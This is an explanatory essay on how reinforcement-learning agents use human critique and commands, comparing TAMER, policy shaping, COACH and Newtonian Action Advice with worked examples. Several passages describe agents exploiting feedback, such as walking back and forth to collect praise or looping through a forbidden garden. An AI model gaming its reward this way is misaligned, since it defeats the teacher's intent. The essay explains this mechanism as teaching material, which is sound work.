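# How agents use human feedback, and why the people teaching them cannot tell

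## People who teach agents, and what they need to see

A teachable agent is a computer program or robot that changes its behaviour in response to what people tell it. It may be a character in a game, a robot that tidies a kitchen, or a chatbot. The person who gives the feedback is the teacher, and most teachers have no training in machine learning. Researchers in interactive machine learning, the field that builds such agents, want such people to be able to teach a machine a task in their own way. A recurring difficulty in their work is that teachers often cannot tell whether or how the agent used their feedback.

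In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening (2018) had 24 people, including a piano teacher, a lawyer and a Marine veteran, train agents by talking to them. The agents played Radiation World, a small video game in which the agent must find an injured person and carry him to the exit without walking through leaked radiation. Each participant trained two agents, one of which learned from spoken praise and blame. Suppose that this agent steps towards the radiation, the teacher says "bad", and on the next attempt the agent takes the same step from the same square.

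The agent may have repeated the step for any of several reasons. The speech-recognition software may have missed the word. The program that sorted remarks into positive and negative, trained on film reviews, may have misclassified it. The agent may have applied the word to a different step from the one the teacher meant. It may have lowered its rating of the intended step, but not enough for another step to rate higher. Or another step did rate higher, and the agent repeated the bad one anyway, because learning agents sometimes try steps that do not look best. The teacher sees the same repeated step in every case, but the sensible response differs: speak up, use another word, speak sooner, say it again, or wait.

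### How a reinforcement learner learns

The last two possibilities are ordinary events in reinforcement learning, the method behind most of the game and robot learners in this literature. At each moment the agent is in some state, which in a game might be the square it stands on and whether it is already carrying the injured person. The agent picks an action, such as a step to the right, arrives in a new state and receives a reward, a number the designer has fixed in advance for each outcome. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A good policy collects a lot of reward over the long run, so the agent also keeps a value for each state, which is its estimate of the total reward it will collect from that state onwards.

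Learning consists of correcting the estimates. The survey by Najar and Chetouani (2020), *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, gives the standard rule for doing so after one step:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the stored value of the state the agent left, and V(s′) is the stored value of the state it reached. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The temporal-difference error δ is the gap between the value the agent expected and its new estimate after one step. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap the agent closes in each update. Many agents store a value for each action in each state instead of one per state, but the arithmetic is much the same.

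An example explains much of what puzzles teachers. In *Grounding Insight*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) simulated a cleaning robot on an eight-by-eight grid. The robot received +0.5 for cleaning a patch of dirt, −1.0 for breaking a vase and +1.0 for reaching the exit, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.95. If all values start at zero, the error on the robot's final step is 1.0 the first time it reaches the exit, and the value of that step rises to 0.1. The step before it gains nothing, because it led to a square that was still worth zero. On the next trip along the same route, that earlier step has an error of 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, and its value rises to 0.0095. Credit for the exit moves back one step per trip, so on a ten-step route with no other reward, the robot's first move earns no credit before the tenth trip.

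The robot is learning during its first nine trips, but somebody who watches them may well conclude that it isn't, because it still wanders off from the start as aimlessly as ever. Hilpert and colleagues make the general point that agents often learn most when they appear to fail.

An agent that always took the best-looking action would never find out about the others, so designers make it explore by sometimes trying them. A common scheme is to pick the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with a small probability, which for the cleaning robot started at 0.1. At that rate, an agent with four possible moves still makes a given poor move on about one in forty visits to a state. A teacher who has just criticised that move cannot tell that the agent chose it at random. *Towards Transparency of TD-RL Robotic Systems with a Human Teacher* (2020) concludes that reinforcement learning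 intrinsically lacks transparency, because errors and exploration are part of how it works. That seems right if the teacher sees only the agent's behaviour, but it does not rule out showing the teacher something else as well.

### What each kind of feedback can express

Teachers have several ways to intervene, and these differ in how much they convey and in what they demand of the teacher.

A critique is a judgement, good or bad, of something the agent has already done. Its main advantage is that the teacher need not know the solution. People can see that a robot should not have dropped a plate even if they could not say how it should have gripped it. But a critique carries less information than a recommendation. According to *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020), a yes-or-no critique carries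 one bit, while a recommendation of one action out of eight carries three. In Radiation World, where the agent can move in four directions, "bad" rules out one move and leaves three to try.

When critique is the only channel people have, they use it to steer the agent's future actions as well as to judge its past ones, as Najar and Chetouani report from earlier experiments. A teacher may say "good" to mean "yes, carry on that way", but the agent reasonably takes it as credit for what it just did.

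A rating adds degree to the judgement: two out of five, say, for an afternoon's cleaning. It does not pick out the moment that spoiled the afternoon. People's numbers are also a poor fit for the algorithms that consume them, since, according to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the numerical rewards that humans give are usually not optimal ones. (The thumbs-up button on a chatbot is a rating cut down to its simplest form.)

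Action advice is a command about what the agent should do next, such as "go right". It spares the agent a search, but the teacher must know the correct move and give it in time. The command's scope can also be unclear. "Right" could mean one step or all the way to the wall, and it could apply to this square only or to every square like it. A written rule would state its conditions, but the agent has to infer those of a spoken command from context, as Najar and Chetouani point out. Critique asks less of teachers, but in a trial by Bignold and colleagues with twenty people who knew no machine learning, the ten who told the agent what to do gave more accurate feedback than the ten who judged its actions, and continued giving it for longer. The groups were small, so the result is suggestive at most.

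A correction, like a critique, comes after the event, but it also supplies a better action, such as "you should have walked round the carpet with that wet mop." The agent has to apply it to a situation that has already passed, and the designer has to map the teacher's words to the agent's actions, which is more work than setting up two buttons. In a demonstration, the teacher performs the task, for instance by guiding the robot's arm, and so gives the agent a whole sequence of states and actions. Demonstrations give the teacher more control than any other kind of feedback. However, they require unbroken attention, and some of the people who would most like a household robot are physically unable to show it what to do.

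None of these kinds explicitly includes a general rule or a reason. If I demonstrate how to clean one table with one bottle, my choice of bottle might depend on the wood, the room or nothing at all. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) surveyed 141 papers and classified remarks such as "wooden surfaces like this always need the special cleaner" separately, as descriptive feedback.

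Terminology is inconsistent across the original papers. Najar and Chetouani use "advice" for everything except demonstration. Bignold and colleagues call critique "evaluative advice" and commands "informative advice". Other papers use "feedback" to mean only critique. A finding about "advice" may therefore be about critique.

### Three questions a teacher has

Transparency of feedback use is how well a teacher can tell whether the agent received any given piece of feedback, what the agent took it to mean, and what changed because of it.

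The teacher's three questions correspond fairly closely to the steps by which a machine takes advice. Najar and Chetouani summarise an old scheme with five steps: the machine receives the advice, converts it into an internal representation, puts that into a usable form, integrates it with what the machine already knows, and judges its worth. The first question concerns the first step, the second concerns the next two, and the third concerns the last two. The judging step is easy to forget, but an agent can receive a command, interpret it correctly and still give it little weight against its own experience.

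An agent's behaviour can answer one or two of the questions and leave the third open. Suppose the teacher says "right" and the agent immediately steps right. It evidently received the word and took it to mean a step to the right, but the teacher cannot tell whether it learned anything. In one common design, the command affects only the current choice of action and leaves the agent's policy and values unchanged, so the agent can learn only from the reward that the step happens to bring. This agent may well go left the next time it visits the square. Krening built an agent that stores the command and follows it on every return to the square, but the two agents look exactly alike when the command is first given.

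Other signals leave different gaps in what the teacher knows. A lamp that blinks whenever the microphone picks up a word shows only that the agent received it. A caption reading "bad: counted against the last step left" also shows how the agent interpreted the word, but not what effect it had.

Teachers fill such gaps from the behaviour they can see. In interviews with observers for *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) found that people try to work out the agent's goals, what it knows, how it decides and how it learns. Behaviour can mislead them in both directions. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. In three of them, the robot learned nothing from the teaching, but its scripted movements and gaze gave an impression of learning, and teachers exaggerated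 their actions and adjusted their timing to help it. A robot that does update at every step may show no sign of it until the change is large enough to see. The review is preliminary and three studies are few, but they show that an agent can seem responsive while learning nothing from its teacher.

A single score for transparency hides these distinctions. Krening asked participants to rate each agent's use of feedback from 0 (non-transparent) to 10 (clear). The ratings can show that one agent seemed clearer than another. But a score of four could come from a teacher who doubted that the microphone worked or from one who knew that the agent had heard every word and saw no effect, and the designer would have to fix a different problem in each case.

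### Why the engineer's view does not help the teacher

Engineers have long had tools for looking inside a learning system, but most were not made for teachers. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) found that most explanation methods in use served machine-learning engineers who were debugging a model, rather than the people the model affected. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026) cites earlier work in which even data scientists often over-trusted and misused such tools.

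The cleaning robot's world has 64 squares and four combinations of clean and dirty patches, which makes 256 states. With four possible moves in each state, the robot's table holds 1,024 values. An engineer can save the table before and after a critique and see which entry changed. A log file shows when the critique was given and whether the software treated it as positive or negative. A learning curve, which plots the reward per attempt over the course of training, shows whether the agent is improving overall. These records are accurate, but they are useful only to a reader who knows which square state 137 refers to, or whether a drop of 0.1 is large. In a large neural network, even the engineer has no such table to inspect, because no single weight represents a single square.

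The learning curve is also a poor guide for teachers because it tracks the designer's reward rather than what the teacher wants. In Krening's simulations of Radiation World, the shortest route ran beside the radiation, took 10 steps and earned 102 points. A route that kept clear of the radiation took 12 steps and earned 100. A teacher who taught the agent to take the safer route would have succeeded, but the curve would have shown a slight decline.

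So more technical detail is unlikely to help. *Explainability for Embedding AI* (2025), which surveyed developers who had tried explanation tools, concludes that the tools are useful only to people with prior knowledge, and that the internal mechanisms are opaque to end users either way. The teacher who said "bad" needs only one sentence from the log: the agent received "bad", counted it against the step towards the radiation, and now usually goes down from that square, though it will still sometimes try the old step.

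Developers do not reliably write that sentence unprompted. Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, asked 194 participants in a graduate course to write explanations for a device that screens patients for diabetic eye disease. The participants had already had 160 minutes of lectures on explanation techniques and a lab session. Most of them used the technical libraries competently but produced explanations that nurses and patients could not have used. The most frequent fault was writing for other developers. Stricter enforcement of a written policy on explanations increased formal compliance, but the explanations still suited their readers poorly. The participants were students, and the device was a classifier that nobody was trying to teach, so the result applies to teachable agents only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, because whoever builds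 a teachable agent also knows what state 137 is and can easily forget that the teacher does not.

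## Trace what a criticism or a command does inside the agent

What such a sentence should contain depends on the rule the agent uses to turn feedback into behaviour. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) sorts these rules by the part of the agent they change: the reward, the stored values or the policy. Teachers may need to say "bad" only once under one rule but more than a dozen times under another.

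A single square in Radiation World is enough to compare five of these rules. The agent has four possible moves and currently prefers right, which leads towards the radiation. The teacher says "bad" each time it moves right. The numbers for this square are invented, but the formulas are the published ones.

### Critique as reward

The oldest method treats the teacher's word as a payment. The designer turns "good" into +1 and "bad" into −1, and adds the result to whatever the environment pays:

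r′ = r + βh

Here h is the feedback and β is a fixed number that scales its influence. Q-learning, a common method that stores a value Q for each action in each state, then makes its usual update with the new total:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r′ + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

The term max Q(s′, ·) is the value of the best action in the next state, and the bracketed expression is the temporal-difference error, which includes the teacher's feedback.

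Suppose "right" has a value of 1.0 and the best alternative 0.6. The learning rate is 0.1, the discount factor is 0.95 and β is 1. The environment gives no reward for this step, and the best action in the next square keeps a value of 1.0. The first "bad" produces an error of −1 + 0.95 − 1.0 = −1.05, so the value of "right" falls to 0.895. Further criticisms lower it to 0.801, 0.715, 0.639 and 0.570. A greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest value, therefore needs five criticisms before it switches to the alternative. The teacher sees four failures and then a sudden success, although the fifth criticism lowered the value less than the first.

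If the agent goes right and the teacher says nothing, the update pulls the value back up towards 0.95, because the next square is still worth reaching. A teacher who criticises only every other visit therefore needs six criticisms spread over eleven visits. Suppose five criticisms have changed the agent's behaviour, but it then steps right while exploring at random and the teacher says nothing. The value rises from 0.570 to 0.608, back above 0.6, and the agent returns to its old habit. The teacher would reasonably conclude that the agent had ignored all five criticisms.

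The criticism also affects the squares that lead to this one. Once "right" no longer has the highest value, the best value in this square is 0.6 instead of 1.0, and later updates pass the lower value back to those squares. Without anyone asking it to, the agent may start to avoid this square altogether.

Designers have found other problems with this method. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes an early learner that counted praise as +0.5, blame as −0.5 and silence as zero. It learned useful policies from consistent feedback but worse ones when the feedback was inconsistent. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes reward cycles. If the teacher praises every step towards the exit and says nothing about steps away from it, an agent that maximises praise does best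 by walking back and forth and never leaving.

To prevent this, the teacher would have to keep track of the feedback and make the blame for a blunder outweigh all the praise that the agent later earns for limiting the damage (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015, *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*). The number of points that each piece of feedback is worth is also arbitrary. When Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) tuned a learner of this kind in *Policy Shaping*, the best value for a "right" or "wrong" was 100 points in a small Pac-Man game and 1 point in a small version of Frogger.

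### TAMER: predicting what the teacher would say

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, left the environment's reward out entirely. Their framework, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), learns to predict how the teacher would judge each action in each state. The agent then takes the action with the best prediction. In its simplest form, with one stored prediction Ĥ for each action in each state, the update is

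Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α[h − Ĥ(s, a)]

This formula has no term for the next state. Knox and Stone reason that an attentive teacher has already considered the long-term consequences, so the agent doesn't need to add up future judgements.

If the predictions for "right" and the best alternative again start at 1.0 and 0.6, with the same learning rate, three criticisms now bring "right" below the alternative, as its prediction falls to 0.8, 0.62 and then 0.458. Under Q-learning, the high value of the next square kept the value of "right" up, but TAMER's update doesn't include the next square's value. TAMER also skips the update when it receives no feedback, whether the teacher has looked away or is satisfied. A correction therefore lasts until the teacher gives feedback that contradicts it.

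How many criticisms it takes to change the agent's action depends on its history. An untaught agent predicts zero for every action, so one "bad" lowers "right" to −0.1, below the other three, and the agent does something else on its next visit. After much praise for the same action, one "bad" has no visible effect. Criticism can therefore seem to work early in a lesson and stop working later, even though the rule hasn't changed.

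Most TAMER agents don't store a separate number for every state. They calculate the prediction from features of the situation, and each criticism adjusts the weights of the features that were present. For a Tetris player, Li, Hung and colleagues (2013), in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, used 46 features, among them the height of each column and the number of holes. A "bad" for a piece that left a hole lowers the prediction for other placements that leave holes, including some on boards that have never come up. The effect may thus appear somewhere other than where the teacher gave the criticism. (The game screen flashed red for blame and blue for praise, which confirmed only receipt.)

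In fast tasks, the agent must also work out which step the teacher meant. Knox and Stone assume that nobody reacts in less than 0.2 seconds, and divide each judgement among recent steps according to how likely it is that the teacher was responding to each one. They tried this in Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The agent chose an action about every 0.15 seconds and spread each keypress evenly over the period from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. If the teacher pressed a key just as a step ended, that step got none of the judgement, the one before it got 25%, and the two before that got 37.5% each. No step could get more than 37.5%, so most of the judgement went to steps the teacher did not mean.

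The method still works well. After two practice runs, nine people trained Tetris agents that cleared an average of about 66 lines per game by the third game. Most of them stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought the agent couldn't improve any further, and its policy did not change after that.

In TAMER, praise can weaken the behaviour that earned it, which would confuse a teacher. MacGlashan and colleagues taught a wheeled robot to stay put when it saw a ball, using many rapid presses of the praise button, which the software added together. They then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, the robot correctly stayed where it was, but after they rewarded it with a single press, it drove forward.

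The formula explains why. Suppose the robot predicts a score of 5 for staying and 4 for driving, with a learning rate of 0.3. If the teacher presses +1 once to approve of staying, that score is four points below the prediction, so the prediction for staying drops to 5 + 0.3 × (1 − 5) = 3.8. Driving now has the higher predicted score.

### Policy shaping: adding up the evidence

The method that Griffith and colleagues call policy shaping treats each "right" or "wrong" as evidence about which action is the correct one. (Other papers use the same name for a whole family of rules, and MacGlashan and colleagues use it for a teaching strategy.) The agent counts the positive labels for an action in a state and subtracts the negative ones, which gives a score Δ. It also holds a figure C for the probability that any one label is correct. Going by the teacher alone, the probability that the action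 is good is

P_c(a) = C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

With no feedback, Δ is zero and the result is 0.5. The agent multiplies this by P_q(a), the probability that it would have chosen the action on its own experience, and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

P(a) = P_q(a) P_c(a) / Σ_b P_q(b) P_c(b)

It then picks an action at random according to these probabilities.

Suppose the agent's own probabilities are 0.7 for "right" and 0.1 for each of the three other moves, and C is 0.8. After one "bad", P_c is 0.2 for "right" and 0.5 for each alternative. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for "right" and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for each alternative, so the agent moves right about 48% of the time (0.14 out of 0.29). After two criticisms it moves right about 22% of the time, and after three about 7%.

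Every criticism has an effect under this rule, but the teacher can see it only as a change in how often the agent goes right. After two criticisms, the agent still has a slightly better than even chance of going right at least once in its next three visits.

The result depends heavily on C, which the designer chooses and the teacher never sees. Cederborg and colleagues set it to 0.7 for their 26 human teachers. At that setting, the same agent would still go right 58% of the time after one criticism and 42% after two. At 0.5, feedback has no effect, and below 0.5 it works in reverse.

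*Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) simulated eight teachers whose accuracy ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. An agent that estimated each teacher's accuracy did clearly better than one that assumed 0.8 for everybody. Once the agent knows that a teacher is always wrong, that teacher is as useful as one who is always right, because the agent can respond to "bad" by repeating the action more often. This is statistically sound, but the teacher would be unlikely to see it that way.

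The formula above also assumes that more than one action can be correct. Griffith and colleagues give another version for when only one is, in which a "bad" for one move counts as evidence for the other three. In that version, with C at 0.8, the agent would move right about 37% of the time after one criticism and 13% after two.

Meanwhile the agent continues to learn from the environment. Suppose going right brings a high reward, and experience has raised the agent's own probability of going right from 0.7 to 0.99. The agent still has the two criticisms on record, but it now goes right 92% of the time instead of 22%.

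With a simulated teacher who judged every move correctly, policy shaping easily beat using critique as reward. On a scale where 0 is the unaided learner and 1 is the best possible score, Griffith and colleagues report 0.77 against 0.54 in Pac-Man and 0.45 against 0.11 in Frogger. Human feedback also helped on one Pac-Man board, where agents that learned with feedback from Cederborg's participants averaged 462 points, compared with 426 for agents with no teacher. But those participants judged recorded games, so they never saw an agent respond to their feedback.

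### COACH: better or worse than usual

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the method that MacGlashan and colleagues propose, takes "bad" to mean "worse than what you normally do". The technical name for this comparison is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the average value of the actions in that state, weighted by how often the agent takes each one. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 0.6 and 1.0. While the agent nearly always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about 0.6 and deserves praise. Once the agent nearly always takes the best action, the middle one has an advantage of about −0.4 and deserves blame. A teacher who first praises an action and later criticises it would be inconsistent under TAMER's model of feedback, but COACH's model predicts this change.

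In ordinary actor-critic learning, the agent estimates the advantage of each step from the temporal-difference error. COACH does without that calculation and puts the teacher's feedback in its place:

θ ← θ + αh ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy π, and the fraction is the direction in which they must move to make the latest action more likely. Praise moves them in that direction and blame moves them the opposite way.

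In a common kind of policy, each action has a preference score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. With the same starting probabilities as before (0.7 for "right" and 0.1 for each of the other three actions) and a learning rate of 0.1, one "bad" lowers the score for "right" by 0.1 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.03 and raises the others by 0.01 each. The probability of going right falls from 70% to 69.2%. It takes 17 criticisms to bring it below 50%. A designer can speed this up with a higher learning rate, but then a mistaken word also does more damage.

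The version for robots also has to deal with time. The wheeled robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The software assigned each button press to the decision six steps earlier, to allow for reaction time, and used an eligibility trace to spread it further back. The trace is a fading record of recent decisions:

e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ ← θ + αhe

The factor λ sets how quickly the record fades. For the +1 and −1 buttons it was 0.95, so a decision lost half its share of the credit in just under half a second. For the +4 button it was 0.9999, so losing half took nearly four minutes. A press of +4 therefore rewarded a decision from two minutes earlier at about 70% of full strength.

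The robot learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each, but the trainer was one of the researchers and knew what each button did. Someone who pressed +4 only to reward an especially nice turn would also have reinforced everything that came before it.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) show in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can also settle on a suboptimal policy, because it ignores the discount factor and so gives distant rewards too much weight. They fix this by multiplying each update by γ^t, where t is the number of steps since the attempt began, and prove that the corrected version converges under three kinds of feedback: rewards for each step, right-or-wrong labels, and judgements of advantage. But with this correction and a discount factor of 0.95, a "bad" at step 20 has only about 36% of the weight of a "bad"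 at the start. I can't think of a way for a teacher to discover this by watching, and few designers would think to mention it.

### Newtonian Action Advice: a command that persists

Krening's agent takes commands instead of critique. The name comes from a comparison with moving objects: a command pushes the agent in some direction, and after a while friction brings the push to an end. At each step, Krening's algorithm does the following:

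1. If the teacher has just given a command, the agent stores it for the current state, replacing any older command there, and starts a counter.
2. While the counter runs, the agent carries out the command at every step. It also stores the command for each state it passes through that has none yet.
3. Once the counter has run out, the agent follows the stored command in any state that has one. In all other states, ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action.
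4. The agent collects the reward and updates its values as usual.

The length of the push, in steps, is the desired duration in seconds multiplied by the number of steps the agent takes per second:

S = Δt × U

In a game that runs at two steps per second, a command meant to last 2.5 seconds persists for 2.5 × 2 = 5 steps. Krening suggests starting with a duration between two and eight seconds. Anything below half a second is too short for the teacher to notice.

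The algorithm applies no learning rate and no assumed accuracy to a command, and chance plays no part in whether the agent obeys.

In simulations with S set to 5, the agent needed only two commands, "down" and "right", to complete the rescue in 10 steps on every attempt, including the first. Without persistence, the teacher would have needed to give ten commands. Four commands (right, down, left, right) produced the 12-step route that avoids the radiation. Krening also compared the method with policy shaping, using a simulated teacher with the same knowledge for both. The agent that received commands on 20% of steps learned faster than the policy-shaping agent that received critique on 98% of steps.

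More persistence did not always help. When the simulated teacher gave commands on 20% of steps, an agent with S = 5 did better at first than one with S = 1, but later earned less reward and took more steps because persistent commands pushed it into walls. A "down" that persists for five steps may bring the agent to a wall after three. The agent then stores "down" for the square beside the wall and keeps pushing against the wall, because a stored command always takes precedence over the agent's own learning.

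A person would see this and say "right" straight away. The simulated teacher spoke at random moments, whether or not the agent was stuck, and the faulty commands persisted for many attempts. Krening concludes that a designer who relied only on simulation might have rejected the longer setting because of a fault that human teachers would quickly correct. This is plausible, but it assumes the teacher is still watching.

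### Six reasons why the effect is hard to see

The formulas account for six causes of opacity, but no rule suffers from all of them equally.

| Cause | Critique as reward | TAMER | Policy shaping | COACH | Newtonian Action Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before the first possible sign | Until the next visit | Until the next visit | Until the next visit | Until the next visit | One step |
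| Chance in the choice of action | If the agent explores | None in the greedy version | Yes | Yes | None where a command applies |
| Small updates | Yes | Yes | Depends on C | Yes | No |
| Credit to the wrong step | Yes | Spread over several steps | Yes | Spread over several steps | If the command comes late |
| No return to the same situation | Yes | Less, with shared features | Yes | Less, with shared features | Yes, beyond the squares the push covers |
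| Environmental reward overrides the teacher | Yes | No | Yes | No | Not where a command applies |

Small updates are hardest to notice when the agent chooses its actions at random. A greedy agent keeps taking the same action until the updates add up enough to rank another action higher, and then it switches. In an agent that chooses at random, small updates only change how often it takes each action, and people would have to count to detect the change. To tell an action taken 48% of the time from one taken 70% of the time with the confidence researchers usually require (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection), an observer would need about 30 visits to the same square. To detect the shift from 70% to 69.2% in the COACH example, the observer would need roughly 18,000.

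Those visits may never happen, because situations that look the same to the teacher can be different states to the agent. In Griffith and colleagues' Pac-Man game, the state includes the ghost's position and direction and the remaining food. A teacher who criticises a turn in the top corner will expect a different turn there next time, but if the ghost has moved, the agent has no feedback for that state. Tetris has more than 2^200 possible boards, so an agent that stored criticisms board by board would hardly ever use one. Shared features let the agent apply a criticism to other boards, but the teacher can no longer tell which other situations it will affect.

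People's reaction times explain much of the misplaced credit. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, feedback typically arrives 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event, by which time their robot had made 6 to 24 more decisions. Griffith and colleagues leave this problem to future work, and their agent attaches every label to the action it has just performed. Commands can also arrive late. If the agent takes two steps per second, a teacher who takes 0.8 seconds to say "down" may be a square too late, and the agent will store the command for the wrong place.

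Some agents are designed to let environmental reward override the teacher. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) tested eight ways of adding a trained TAMER model to an agent that also learns from reward. They required the teacher's influence to fade so that the agent would still find the policy that earns the most reward. In several methods, the weight of the teacher's judgements shrank by 2% after every attempt, which leaves about 13% after 100 attempts.

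The best combinations outperformed both the TAMER agent and the reward learner on their own, so the fading does no harm by the designer's measure. For the teacher, though, a correction that once worked gradually stops working, and no single event marks the change. Krening expects people in this position to feel that the agent has disregarded their instructions, and so to feel powerless.

### The price of obedience

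Whether the teacher's influence should fade depends on the purpose of the teaching. If the purpose is to shorten training, the agent can drop the advice once it has found something better, but if it is to have the task done the teacher's way, the agent has to keep following the advice. Krening chose the second aim, which sacrificed little reward in Radiation World because the safer route earns almost as much as the shortest one.

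But the agent cannot tell a preference from a mistake. Suppose the teacher says "left" and the speech-recognition software transcribes it as "right". The agent walks into the radiation on that attempt and every later one. It updates its values after every step, so they reflect the loss, but the algorithm never uses them in that square. One new command in the same square would fix this, but the teacher has to be there to give it and has to know which square needs it.

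Persistence makes a misheard command harder to correct. With S at 5, the agent can store a misheard "right" in five squares. When the teacher corrects the first, the new command replaces only the one stored there. The correction may persist as the agent crosses some of the other four, but the algorithm writes a persisting command only into states that have none, so the old entries remain. The agent follows the correction while it persists, but may still turn right if it later reaches one of those squares by another route.

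The alternatives also have drawbacks. A designer could let the agent follow stored commands only some of the time, but Krening reports that this made people more frustrated, because the agent seemed to ignore them. Policy shaping assumes a fixed accuracy for the teacher's feedback, so it discounts good advice along with bad. TAMER relies entirely on the teacher's judgements, and in some of Knox and Stone's comparisons its performance levelled off below that of agents that learned from reward alone.

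Knox and Stone describe human feedback as rich but flawed, and the environment's reward as poor in information but flawless by definition. That reward is flawless only for the task as the designer defined it, which may not be the task the teacher has in mind. But when the teacher makes a mistake, the reward may be the system's only evidence of it. An obedient agent could still use this evidence by telling the teacher, for example, that the command "right" in a particular square has lost points on each of the last ten attempts, and that the teacher may want to change it.

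## Find out what teachers believe the agent is doing

A warning that a command keeps losing points does little to help a teacher who thinks the agent is being stubborn, so it is worth finding out what teachers already believe before designing such messages. A person's beliefs about how an agent works and learns are called a mental model. Researchers have studied these beliefs by analysing the feedback people give and by asking them directly.

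### Rewards that point forward

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), 18 people taught a virtual robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Sophie was an ordinary Q-learner in a kitchen with about 10,000 states. Participants dragged the mouse up to send a positive message and down to send a negative one, but could not give commands. They could also click on an object to show that the message was about it. The software recorded these clicks, but the learning algorithm ignored them and treated every message as an ordinary reward.

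The instructions described the messages as feedback, but many people used them to show Sophie what to do next. The clearest evidence is that 15 of the 18 participants praised an empty bowl or tray while Sophie was facing the shelf it stood on. Nobody would praise an empty bowl on a shelf as an achievement, so the praise must have meant something like "pick this up". Q-learning credits such praise to Sophie's last action, which might have been putting down the spoon.

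Almost 70% of the messages were positive, and most participants already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was behaving correctly. Some said in interviews that they expected the robot to learn better from praise. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may also have stopped criticising Sophie because it showed no immediate reaction to negative messages and so seemed to ignore them. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

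Participants did correct some of their beliefs. Many stopped clicking on objects because it didn't seem to work, and they were right. They also gave more feedback per action as training went on, although the researchers had expected less. Several said they had realised that their messages helped even when nothing happened straight away. All but one participant taught the task successfully, so a teacher can do well without understanding the algorithm.

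### Praise as a message

Teachers' beliefs about what praise is for are harder to change. Most teachers use praise to say "that was the right step", but a Q-learner treats it as a reward to maximize. People seem to understand punishment from other people as a message too. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a painful one if it conveys the message.

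Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, tested which kind of learner teachers have in mind. They asked 39 people to train 24 virtual dogs to reach a house by a path without entering the garden. Each dog took one step, and the participant responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). If the dog treats feedback as a message about which steps are right, the teacher only has to praise right steps and scold wrong ones. If the dog tries to collect rewards, the teacher must also avoid reward cycles, in which a round trip earns more praise than blame.

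Ho and colleagues added up each person's responses along a six-step loop that followed the path, cut through the garden and returned to the start. For 36 of the 39 people the total was positive, with an average of +1.20. Although 92% said a dog would choose two scoldings followed by four praises over nothing at all, they hadn't planned their feedback around that preference.

The teachers also used two distinct styles. Seventeen judged whether each step was correct. Another 17 praised the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. An agent that treats this praise as feedback on its last action will learn that walking away from the house is acceptable.

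Feedback also depends on what the teacher has seen before. MacGlashan and colleagues showed people a virtual dog that had to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. In the first two attempts, the dog crossed the forbidden cells, took a safe detour or took the best route, depending on the group. In the third attempt, it took the detour in every group. On a scale from −50 to +50, feedback on the first step of that attempt averaged +9.8 from people who had seen the dog cross forbidden cells, −18.3 from those who had already seen the detour, and −10.8 from those who had seen the best route.

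Individual responses varied widely, but the change from praise to blame is the one that COACH's model of feedback predicts.

### How a wrong belief makes behaviour worse

The loop in the garden shows how a reasonable belief can lead to bad teaching. Suppose the dog is a Q-learner with a discount factor of 0.95, and the teacher believes the dog takes praise to mean "correct". The teacher gives +0.5 for each right step, including the step out of the garden, and −0.5 for each of the two steps into and through it.

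One lap of the loop then earns four praises and two scoldings:

4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = +1.0

If the house is six steps away, walking straight there earns +3.0, but then the rewards stop. With discounting, that walk is worth about 2.65 and endless laps about 3.69, so a dog that has learned perfectly from this feedback will keep trampling the flowers.

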